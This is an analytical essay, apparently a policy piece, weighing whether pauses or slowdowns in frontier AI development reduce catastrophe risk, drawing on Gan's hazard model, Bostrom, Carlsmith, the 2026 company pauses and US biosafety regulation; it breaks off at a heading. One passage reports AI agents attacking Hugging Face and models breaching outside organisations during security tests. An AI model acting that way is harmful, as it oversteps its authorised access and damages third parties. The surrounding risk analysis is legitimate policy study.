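Gan's main example is a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario. The company's compute does not grow during that year, and safety research keeps its usual 5 per cent share.

1. Twelve months of research add 12 × 0.086, or 1.03, to the stock of safety knowledge.
2. This multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.356.
3. The cumulative hazard of the 18 months after the pause falls from 1.386 to 0.493.
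4. Waiting adds some hazard from the model already in use. This starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge accumulates, and it comes to 0.018 over the year.
5. The total is 0.511, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40 per cent.

A year's pause thus cuts the risk from 75 to 40 per cent in Gan's example, but this result is not evidence that a pause would work. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan took the AI Futures Project's judgment that a certain policy would reduce the risk to about 40 per cent, and chose a value for the productivity of safety research that made the formula give that figure. The example shows how the parts of the formula fit together, and what someone who accepts the 40 per cent might also have to believe about safety research.

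The AI Futures Project made the underlying judgment about a risk cap rather than a pause. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would limit it. Gan assumes that this would work like a 12-month pause. But a risk cap could also prevent a catastrophe by stopping one badly trained model, even if safety researchers learned nothing extra. In that case, some of the fall from 75 to 40 per cent would come from targeting the danger, and an untargeted delay of the same length would achieve less. This matters a great deal for data-centre limits and similar laws, which delay AI research without assessing each company's risk.

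The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. The next table repeats the calculation for the same pause, with the full-speed risk still at 75 per cent.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's figure | Probability of catastrophe after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Zero | 75.7% |
| A quarter | 66.6% |
| Half | 57.2% |
| The same | 40% |
| Double | 17.1% |

If research achieves nothing, the pause slightly increases the risk, because people live with the first model for an extra year. At a quarter of Gan's figure, the pause still lowers the risk, but by about eight percentage points instead of 35. People who agree on the formula can therefore disagree strongly about whether a one-year pause is worth pushing for.

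Amodei is among those who are optimistic about how productive safety research can be. In his September essay, he called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. That is a good reason to expect safety researchers to learn more from a year now than from a year in 2023, but we can't infer from it whether a month of their work removes 8 per cent of the later danger or 1 per cent.

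The formula has other assumptions that favour a pause. It assumes that everything researchers learn from the first model remains useful for the last one. Gan also stops counting danger at the end of the scenario, reasoning that a very capable AI still under human control could help to align its successors. No journal has peer-reviewed the paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all the output himself.

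Many people also consider a starting risk of 75 per cent much too high. Gan cites a group of forecasters who in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. He reran the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 per cent to see how strict a cap on monthly risk would have to be. If a 12-month pause cuts the cumulative hazard in the same proportion as before, which is what he assumes in these reruns, the probabilities come out as follows:

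| Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| 25% | 10.1% | 14.9 points |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 points |

Cutting the chance of losing control of AI by three percentage points would still be an enormous benefit. However, the lower figures depend on the same guess about productivity, so they don't make the case for a pause any more certain.

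### How much does a delay need to achieve?

A delay can reduce the risk and still do more harm than good overall. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, weighs the drawbacks in an essay on restraining AI development. People alive today would wait longer for the benefits of a safe superintelligence, and civilisation might go longer without its help against other threats to human survival.

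These two downsides of delay suggest a rough threshold for how much it must reduce AI risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would benefit people now alive only if it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future would instead weigh the delay against the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation during the extra year. If that chance is 0.1 per cent and a superintelligence would have removed it, the delay needs to cut AI risk by only 0.1 percentage points. On these assumptions, the threshold is somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point for each year of delay.

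This is a low bar. With a starting risk of 10 per cent, safety research could be only a tenth as productive as Gan's figure and the first year would still cut the risk by about 0.75 points. Further years do less, because there is less risk left to remove. At Gan's full figure, successive years of delay at the start of the scenario would have these effects:

| Years of delay | Risk left | Reduction from the latest year |
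|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 3.8% | 6.2 points |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.1 points |

A person who used the threshold of 0.75 points would accept about three years, and a person who used 0.1 would accept about five. I suspect that the table's figures for the later years are too optimistic. They are right only if researchers learn as much in their fifth year with the same model as in their first, and researchers would probably run out of important things to discover at some point. But the benefit in the first year or two could be much smaller than the table shows and still justify the delay.

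Carlsmith argues for restraint because making AI safe takes time. In his view, a company that lacks the time to make each generation of AI safe before building the next will eventually fail. He accepts that AI systems may come to do most or all alignment research, and considers this very important because human researchers are few and slow. But those systems would also need time. More of them could do more work each month, making each extra month more valuable.

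Carlsmith is impatient with people who admit that humanity's survival might depend on slowing AI but oppose slowing it anyway. In the cases where restraint is needed, he says, their plan amounts to dying. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects all restraint in advance, but it doesn't establish how common those cases are or whether a particular law would provide the restraint they require. Carlsmith mostly wants humanity to have the option of slowing down if the evidence of danger gets stronger, which he calls "building the brakes". He also thinks that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, though he accepts that its drawbacks could sometimes outweigh its benefits, even while serious risk remains.

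He disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to mostly give up technical work and promote restraint instead. The one-month test supports his view. If everybody stopped safety research to campaign for a pause, m would be close to zero, and a successful campaign would gain very little.

### What did companies do with their pauses in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, at least partly for safety or security. These pauses should be a favourable test of whether companies use extra time well, because the companies chose them. By contrast, a company waiting for the Texas grid to connect its data centre has no particular reason to spend that time on alignment.

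Altman said that OpenAI had to pause its own model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios reports that he called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that over the summer the company stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

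These statements cover which training stopped, but not how OpenAI used the researchers and chips instead. OpenAI may have moved people to work on containing its agents, which is what the argument for delay requires. It may also have used the chips to serve customers or run experiments for the next model. Two weeks is a short time to discover anything fundamental about alignment, though it may be long enough to fix a faulty barrier between agents and the internet.

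At the end of August 2026, after its models had breached outside organisations during security tests, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary changes were a good first step. But he said that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing", and that companies needed to use the extra time to put them in place. He also wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across frontier AI companies, instead of each company deciding for itself when to slow down.

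The clearest example of a delay meant to buy time came in November, when Anthropic said it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the company's two reasons, which were to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and the quality of its alignment.

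Anthropic had already described a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights better against theft in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. So at least part of the six weeks was for security work, and the two accounts leave it unclear how much was for alignment. Security is useful because a stolen model could end up with people who remove its safeguards, but protecting the weights doesn't help anyone understand whether the model itself is trustworthy.

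If every frontier company were delayed by six weeks, and safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, the risk in his scenario would fall from 75 per cent to about 70.5 per cent. A starting risk of 10 per cent would fall to about 8.9 per cent. One company's postponement would do much less, because its rivals could keep training. Anthropic's postponement also held back only a future base model. The company kept developing its existing base models and releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

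Anthropic had delayed a release for longer earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Delaying a release limits how many people can use or misuse a model, but it doesn't by itself stop the company from using the model to research the next one.

In November Anthropic also adopted a rule that addresses that problem. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, so safety researchers get the new model first. This gives the time a definite purpose, although two weeks is short and Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

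Tech Trenches, a blog whose author is very critical of Anthropic, points out that outsiders can't check much of this. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see the day it begins. Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough to go ahead, and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a company risks legal trouble if it puts a false statement in a prospectus. I find that persuasive, but the prospectus only supports the claim that a delay happened. It doesn't show how many researchers changed projects or what they learned.

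Outside evaluators working inside the company could in principle find out by comparing the training schedule before and after the decision, looking at how the company reassigned its chips, and asking safety researchers whether they had finished anything they would otherwise have finished too late. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this, but thinks the companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

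## When does slowing everything make things worse?

A general slowdown could do harm even if every company in the world obeyed it. If safety researchers learn nothing useful during the delay, people are just exposed to each dangerous model for longer. Unused chips and ideas may pile up and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the law ends. If superintelligence would have turned out safe, people will die during the delay from diseases it could have cured.

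### Slowing down without learning

A year's pause at the start of Gan's scenario hardly raises the risk, even if safety research is useless, because the model in use during the pause is fairly safe. But many broad laws would slow research throughout, so companies would also spend longer with their most dangerous models. Gan proves (Proposition 7) that this kind of slowdown raises the total hazard if safety research achieves nothing.

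The proof compares two companies whose compute grows at the same rate. One uses its usual share of compute, x₀, for capability research, and a law holds the other to a smaller constant share, x.

1. With the same model and the same total compute, the restricted company does research more slowly by a factor of M = (x₀/x)^½. It therefore reaches every level of capability later.
2. It also spends longer at every level. Let g be the growth in the square root of compute by the time the unrestricted company reaches a level. The restricted company spends M × g ÷ (1 + M × (g − 1)) times as long there. This equals M at the start and falls as compute grows, but it always stays above one.
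3. Without safety knowledge, the total hazard has two parts. The step hazard is the same for both companies, because they make the same advances. The state hazard is larger for the restricted company, because it builds up with time. So the total is larger.

The result also holds if safety research achieves a little, as long as it is little enough.

Gan's example uses compute floors, which are legal minimum shares of compute for stated uses. The floors reserve 25 per cent of compute for safety research and most of the rest for customers, leaving 7.7 per cent for capability research instead of 50. M is then about 2.5, and the company finishes in 30 months instead of 18. If safety research has no effect, the year's delay raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 to about 80 per cent.

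At full speed, state hazard and step hazard each contribute 0.69 to the total. Under the floors, step hazard stays at 0.69 and state hazard rises by 35 per cent, to about 0.93. The whole process takes 67 per cent longer, but most of the extra time comes when the danger is low. The company spends two and a half times as long with its first model and only 27 per cent longer with its last.

A different rule could add the extra time at a worse point. A research-model lag lets companies use only models above a certain age for AI research, which slows them most when their models are improving fastest. In Gan's scenario, this happens near the end. A lag that adds the same year raises the risk by 16.8 points if safety research is useless.

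These figures depend on the scenario. When Gan lengthens the full-speed period from 18 to 36 months, the floors add only 1.7 points. If the risk at full speed were 10 per cent instead of 75, the same proportional rise in hazard would add about 1.6 points.

### How useless does safety research have to be?

Safety researchers will probably learn something, but whether the floors reduce risk depends on how much. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the floors lower the risk by 15.3 points, but if it is only a hundredth as productive, they raise it by 4.6. On these figures, the floors break even at about 7 per cent of the productivity Gan assumes, where a month of safety research removes about 0.6 per cent of later hazard.

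That is a low bar, but the floors also give safety research five times its usual share of compute, which most broad laws wouldn't do. If a law caused the same delay but left safety research with its usual 5 per cent, the break-even point would be about a sixth of Gan's figure, or 1.5 per cent of later hazard a month. For a one-month pause at the start, it is a fiftieth of Gan's figure. A law that slows the whole process therefore requires considerably more progress from safety researchers than an early pause does.

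Someone who thinks safety research is useless should not favor full speed either. Proposition 7 compares two companies that both go on to build the most dangerous model, which a permanent halt would avoid. In Gan's scenario, people could live with the first model for about 49 years before they faced as much hazard as full speed creates in 18 months. The proposition is therefore an argument against slowing down and then building the most dangerous model anyway, and a much weaker argument against stopping.

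The idea is older than Gan's paper. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Damon Binder used a similar distinction in a simple model in 2021. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Binder weighs a background risk that builds up while people wait against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. Binder assumes that safety keeps improving during the wait, so delay can be the best choice in the model. Gan credits the accounting in the third step above to a working paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, which separates risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress.

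The accounting assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed, which is doubtful. A company that takes six months over an advance can test the new model more thoroughly and notice problems in the old one, even if nobody discovers anything new about alignment. If an advance is twice as dangerous when a company makes it twice as fast, the floors would reduce step hazard by about a quarter, and the 5.4 points would shrink to about 1.6.

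### Overhang

If faster advances are more dangerous, a slowdown could increase risk when it ends. Scott Alexander wrote in his Astral Codex Ten post on the 2023 pause debate that a pause on training large models might slightly slow the search for better algorithms, but it wouldn't stop chips from improving. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the hardware that had built up, and AI would progress in one giant jump. He thought gradual progress was safer because people could find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before they had to deal with powerful ones.

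Unused ideas can also accumulate, because researchers may keep inventing techniques that they lack the chips to use. Bostrom notes that during a pause people also miss the chance to learn from living with weaker systems. In an extreme case he describes, the pause lasts until someone can run superintelligence on consumer hardware.

Gan's scenario gives a sense of the size of a chip overhang. Compute doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late has four times as much. One eighth of its compute is then equal to half of what it had before:

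⅛ × 4 = ½

The company can therefore repeat the original research path, a year late, with one eighth of its compute. If it uses half of its compute instead, it starts at twice the original speed and finishes about 11 months after the pause ends, rather than 18. It also passes through the upper half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. The one-year pause delays the final model by only about five months.

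This rush lowers the risk in Gan's model. If safety research is useless and the pause comes at the start, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. The year of waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the company then spends less time with every dangerous model, which removes 0.201. The reduction shrinks relative to the increase if the pause comes later, and a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk.

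Gan points out that this result again depends on the assumption that a faster advance is no more dangerous. For the case where safety research achieves nothing, the next table gives the change in the probability of catastrophe from a starting value of 75 per cent. In the right-hand column, an advance made twice as fast is assumed to be twice as dangerous.

| Type of slowdown | Speed doesn't matter | Twice as fast is twice as dangerous |
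|---|---|---|
| Slower research throughout, under compute floors | +5.4 points | +1.6 points |
| A year's pause, then a rush with all the new compute | −4.7 points | +2.7 points |
| A year's pause, then research at the original pace | +0.7 points | +0.7 points |

The two objections weaken each other. Overhang is most worrying if fast progress is dangerous in itself, but then slowing down has a benefit even when nobody learns anything. If speed doesn't matter, slowing down without learning is more harmful, but there is little reason to fear a rush afterwards. A critic can therefore hold both objections only in moderate form.

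No country has yet held back frontier AI for years and then suddenly lifted the restrictions, so estimates of the danger still rest on theory. The danger also depends heavily on what the law restricts. A ban on large training runs that lets companies keep building data centres creates the largest stock of unused chips. A limit on data centres creates a smaller one if chip makers respond to lower demand by making fewer chips. If they keep making chips at the same rate and store them, the limit may delay AI very little and still cause a jump when it ends.

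### Ending a restriction gradually

A legislature could avoid the rush by lifting the restriction in stages. After a year's pause in Gan's scenario, it could limit companies to using one eighth of their compute for capability research, so that they would progress at the original pace, a year late. Under a law on data centres, a regulator could connect the backlog of data centres over several years instead of on a single day.

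Ending a pause gradually also helps safety researchers, because it gives them more months before the most dangerous models arrive. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which a company moves its capability-research compute to safety. Under his usual assumption about productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the company then repeats its original path. The chance is 20 per cent if a nearly identical pause starts six weeks later and the company then returns to its full research share. Most of the difference probably comes from faster progress after the second pause.

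Nora Belrose doubted in the 2023 debate that governments could manage this. She expected that as countries outside the pause caught up, political pressure would grow to lift it as soon as possible, making a gradual end difficult and a dangerously fast takeoff more likely. She also expected the decision to become a culture-war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research. Matthew Barnett similarly feared that an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the whole overhang, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to survive.

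Belrose's objection is mainly about politics. It would be weaker if every country joined, but domestic companies would still want to use their idle chips, and their investors would want a return. A legislature can reduce the problem by writing the stages into the original law, so that companies know in advance how much compute they may use and when, but a later legislature could still repeal the schedule. A restriction meant to be lifted gradually could therefore end abruptly, and supporters should account for this when they estimate its benefits.

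### People who die waiting

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the fullest argument that delay is itself harmful. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but is also in danger without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer life expectancy when

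(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. These limits say when launching beats never launching, which is a different matter from whether it beats waiting a few years.

Bostrom therefore adds safety progress. The table below is from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The columns give the risk of an immediate launch, and the rows give the proportion of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. The entries show how long to wait if the aim is to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive.

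| Risk removed each year | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 95% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. The best wait also depends on what people value. With a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens it from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best wait drops to zero.

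Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before anyone can build such a system from the time after. He expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the real system, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach the second period quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. A general slowdown today would mostly lengthen the first period, when he expects safety to improve at a moderate rate, more slowly than during the burst.

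### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Bostrom says that he counts only people who are alive now, and he leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. Excluding them makes a large difference, because extinction would prevent all of them from ever living, while a delay of a few years would harm them very little. Carlsmith calls it "morally glaring" to ignore them, and expects several years of well-managed restraint to be worth it.

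People now alive also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected on LessWrong that people usually want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reader also expected others to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, despite its stated limits. Bostrom replied that he would not defend considering only existing people as the correct view overall, but thought it was one part of a more plausible view and worth studying separately.

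Bostrom's model also overstates the harm of waiting, even for people alive today. In the model, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it lowers the risk of AI catastrophe by more than the annual death rate multiplied by the chance of a successful launch. The model represents 40 remaining years of life as a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, but the actual rate is about 0.75 per cent because most people are not yet old.

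If the risk is 20 per cent and progress cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent, waiting that year also loses 2.5 × 0.8, or 2 points, so it is barely worthwhile. At 0.75 per cent, the loss is only 0.6 points, and the same formula gives a best wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the correction still changes the conclusion from hurrying to waiting several years.

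A weaker version of Bostrom's argument holds despite these objections. If superintelligence would have been safe and would have cured people quickly, delaying it means that people die who would have lived, most of them old or sick. A law that delays AI for decades, or that reduces the risk only slightly, could easily do these people more harm than good.

### Would a targeted rule avoid these problems?

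A rule aimed at dangerous capabilities delays fewer benefits than a general slowdown. A data-centre shortage delays a harmless system that designs drugs as well as one that could escape human control, and delaying the harmless system postpones the drugs without making anyone safer. A targeted rule can let that system go ahead. In Bostrom's model, if medicine lowers the death rate in the meantime, it makes sense to wait longer for a safer superintelligence. But a targeted rule that delays superintelligence still delays its benefits, and Carlsmith suspects that narrower and less autonomous systems could not provide all of them.

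Slowing without learning can be a problem under both targeted and untargeted laws. A rule that keeps a company at a dangerous level for longer adds state hazard, even if it targets the danger precisely. A targeted rule can avoid this by restricting use of the dangerous model as well as training of its successor. An untargeted limit on new chips generally leaves the current model in use, so it does not prevent the added hazard.

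Of the ways a slowdown can make things worse, overhang depends least on whether the law targets the most dangerous capabilities. Chips and ideas accumulate under any restriction that holds back the strongest models while the rest of the industry grows. A narrow ban on training those models may build up more unused compute than a broad limit on data centres. An untargeted law may therefore be safer in this respect, if it slows the growth of compute itself and does not end all at once.

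## What happened when broad rules slowed other sciences?

The earlier arguments about delay depend heavily on guesses about how researchers respond when a law restricts their work. The United States has restricted four lines of biological research since the 1970s, and researchers have estimated how two of those restrictions affected output.

| Rule | Period | What it restricted | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
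| Stem-cell funding limit | 2001–09 | Federal money for work on new human embryonic cell lines | Scientists with federal grants |
| Select-agent laws | 2001 onwards | Holding, moving and using listed germs and toxins | Everyone in the country |
| Gain-of-function pause | 2014–17 | Federal money for making three kinds of virus more dangerous | Scientists with federal money |
| Recombinant DNA halt | 1974–75 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Nobody by law, since scientists volunteered |

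None of these rules slowed a whole science the way a national limit on data centres could slow AI. They differ in how closely they target danger. The stem-cell limit was not about accidents or weapons, so it comes closest to an untargeted slowdown. The select-agent laws cover a list of dangerous organisms, but for years they treated everything on the list alike. The other two rules applied to particular experiments that might have created new dangers.

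### Stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Many people objected because the method destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines, so few were useful for developing treatments. States, companies and donors could still fund work on new lines, but scientists who also took federal money had to do that work in separate laboratories.

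Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much this reduced American research. To estimate what would have happened without the rule, they used RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes, as a comparison field. RNAi research also began to grow quickly in the United States in 1998, and no government restricted it.

1. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the rule, and counted the later papers that cited them each year. They counted American and foreign papers separately.
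2. They did the same for 51 important papers on RNAi.
3. They measured how far American stem-cell research fell behind foreign stem-cell research after the rule, beyond any such change in RNAi. This removes the general trend of science spreading to other countries.

American follow-up work fell by about half in 2001, when scientists waited much of the year to hear what Bush would allow. It was 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, but only 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the last year of the data, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

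The recovery depended on money and contacts. The 25 leading American research universities lost about a third of their expected output on average, but recovered nearly all of it after 2003. Other American institutions lost 46 per cent and recovered only partly. Harvard, one of the leading universities, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments also promised money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

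So a fairly mild rule set a field back sharply for about three years, and then the best-connected scientists found ways around it. But Furman and colleagues can't separate the rule's effect from that of the uncertainty before it. Their main figures compare American with foreign output, so they don't directly measure how much research the world lost. Their method also misses research that takes a completely new direction. That matters because in 2006 and 2007 scientists learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, which made embryos unnecessary for much of the work.

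Some scientists probably also switched to animal or adult stem cells, which the rule didn't restrict. When the paper used those fields as the comparison instead of RNAi, American embryonic research was clearly behind only in 2002 and 2003. One would expect this if the rule also affected neighbouring fields, which is why the authors preferred RNAi.

The limit is useful mainly as evidence about how long an untargeted restriction keeps working when researchers can get what it restricts elsewhere. It wasn't meant to make anyone safer, so there was no protective research for it to help or harm.

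### Anthrax and Ebola

In autumn 2001, anthrax spores sent through the mail infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. At the time, a laboratory had to register with the government only if it sent or received one of the listed germs and toxins, called select agents. That October, the USA PATRIOT Act barred some groups of people from having them, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction. A 2002 law required every laboratory that held a select agent to register, secure its stocks, accept inspections and submit its staff for government vetting. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval.

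Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often causes hospital infections and isn't covered by the laws. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers per million dollars of research funding, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

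| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella* became more expensive too, so the laws can't explain the whole rise. If costs for anthrax and Ebola would otherwise have risen by the same 1.5 times, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. (Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, reported that the *Klebsiella* figures stayed the same, in which case the laws might account for more.)

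Even the smaller figures may be overestimates of the laws' effect. Stephen Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee behind the original 1996 rules, points out that the study didn't account for changes in the kind of research. Experiments on monkeys in a high-security laboratory cost far more than experiments in a dish. Universities were also asking scientists to pay more of their salaries out of grants. Morse had a stake in the rules, but these objections are reasonable. The sudden increase in funding probably mattered too, since new laboratories have to buy equipment and train people before they publish anything.

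The laws probably still caused a good part of the increase, because the scientists described how it happened. Some told Elizabeth Casman, who co-wrote the study, that paperwork doubled the length of their projects, as Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. They had to record exact volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, got clearance to enter its most secure area in about a month. Twelve years later, new staff needed six to nine months to get into any containment laboratory, though the Army had also added rules of its own. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades.

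The laws made each paper much more expensive, but the number of papers still rose because government funding grew so much after the attacks. On the figures above, annual funding for anthrax research must have grown roughly sixfold or more for the number of papers to increase. With the same money and lighter rules, there might have been several times as much research.

### Did the select-agent laws hold back vaccines?

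Much of the research on these organisms is protective, because developing vaccines and treatments requires working with them. The laws put the same burdens on these researchers as on everyone else. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that this could leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. They also suggested that many curators had destroyed their collections of microbes to avoid registering them. Morse replied that officials worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that nobody knows how many would have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

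Hensley gave a clearer example of delayed protective work. A soldier had died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in Afghanistan, and his body was sent to a German institute for study. Nine months later, her laboratory was still trying to get a sample of the virus. She said other countries had copied the American rules and become hesitant to share.

Protective research grew despite the rules. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* found that publications increased significantly after 2000, and suggested that the anthrax letters might have caused the increase. Fear of another attack, and the funding it brought, seems to have influenced vaccine researchers more than the paperwork did. However, counts of papers leave out some kinds of harm. In case studies of how the rules affected institutions, Berger (2018) listed abandoned projects, lost training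 and the loss of an institution's ability to do such work.

There is little sign that the work moved abroad. Dias and colleagues found that more organisations joined the research after 2002, and that American and foreign scientists wrote more papers together on Ebola. Joint papers on anthrax became rarer, but only in work that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. The laws should have affected that work least, so they may not have caused the decline. However, more authors left the field than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*.

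In a later survey, 93 per cent of researchers said that the government should regulate these organisms. Morse cites a 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a think tank, in which researchers complained mainly about the cost and time of security upgrades, bureaucracy, tedious inventories of samples and barriers to working with foreign colleagues. Casadevall and Relman also objected that the rules didn't distinguish between degrees of danger. From 2005 the same controls applied to every agent on the list, and a federal advisory board said in 2009 that this made legitimate research on the less dangerous agents difficult. In July 2010 President Barack Obama ordered officials to identify the agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties or devastating economic damage. They chose 13, which now have stricter security than the rest.

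### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it can do something new. In 2012 two groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The announcements led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In 2014 a series of safety failures at federal laboratories revived concern about such experiments, although none of the failures involved them.

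On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also encouraged scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily (*Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2014). The pause did not cover flu surveillance, computer modelling, work on isolated genes, or tests on natural viruses if the tests were unlikely to strengthen them. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project in writing if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

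The NIH first wrote to 18 projects, according to *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) from HHS, the health department that includes the NIH. The count later rose to 21, and officials then let ten of them resume. Five of those were on MERS. That virus doesn't naturally make mice ill, so scientists had to adapt it before they could use mice to test vaccines and drugs. The pause covered making the virus better at infecting mice, even though the purpose was protective.

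The pause was supposed to last about 12 months while advisers worked out a permanent policy, but it lasted just over three years. When the NIH lifted it in December 2017, a review system replaced it for projects expected to create a strengthened germ that could spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. The new rule covered any germ that dangerous, not only the three kinds of virus covered by the pause, but the germ had to be more dangerous than the pause had required. The rule also exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

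HHS's record of *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists only four projects that have gone through that system. Two were flu projects that the pause had stopped. HHS approved both with changes, and they received funding in 2019, more than four years after the pause began. In the meantime, the scientists spent their grants on other experiments, so they lost time on one line of work but did not have to close their laboratories. HHS refused to fund the dangerous parts of the other two projects, one referred in 2019 and one in 2024.

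A count of projects doesn't show how much knowledge the pause delayed, and there is no comparison field to measure the delay against. The official documents also don't record whether similar work moved abroad, which was possible because the pause applied only to US government funding.

### The recombinant DNA halt

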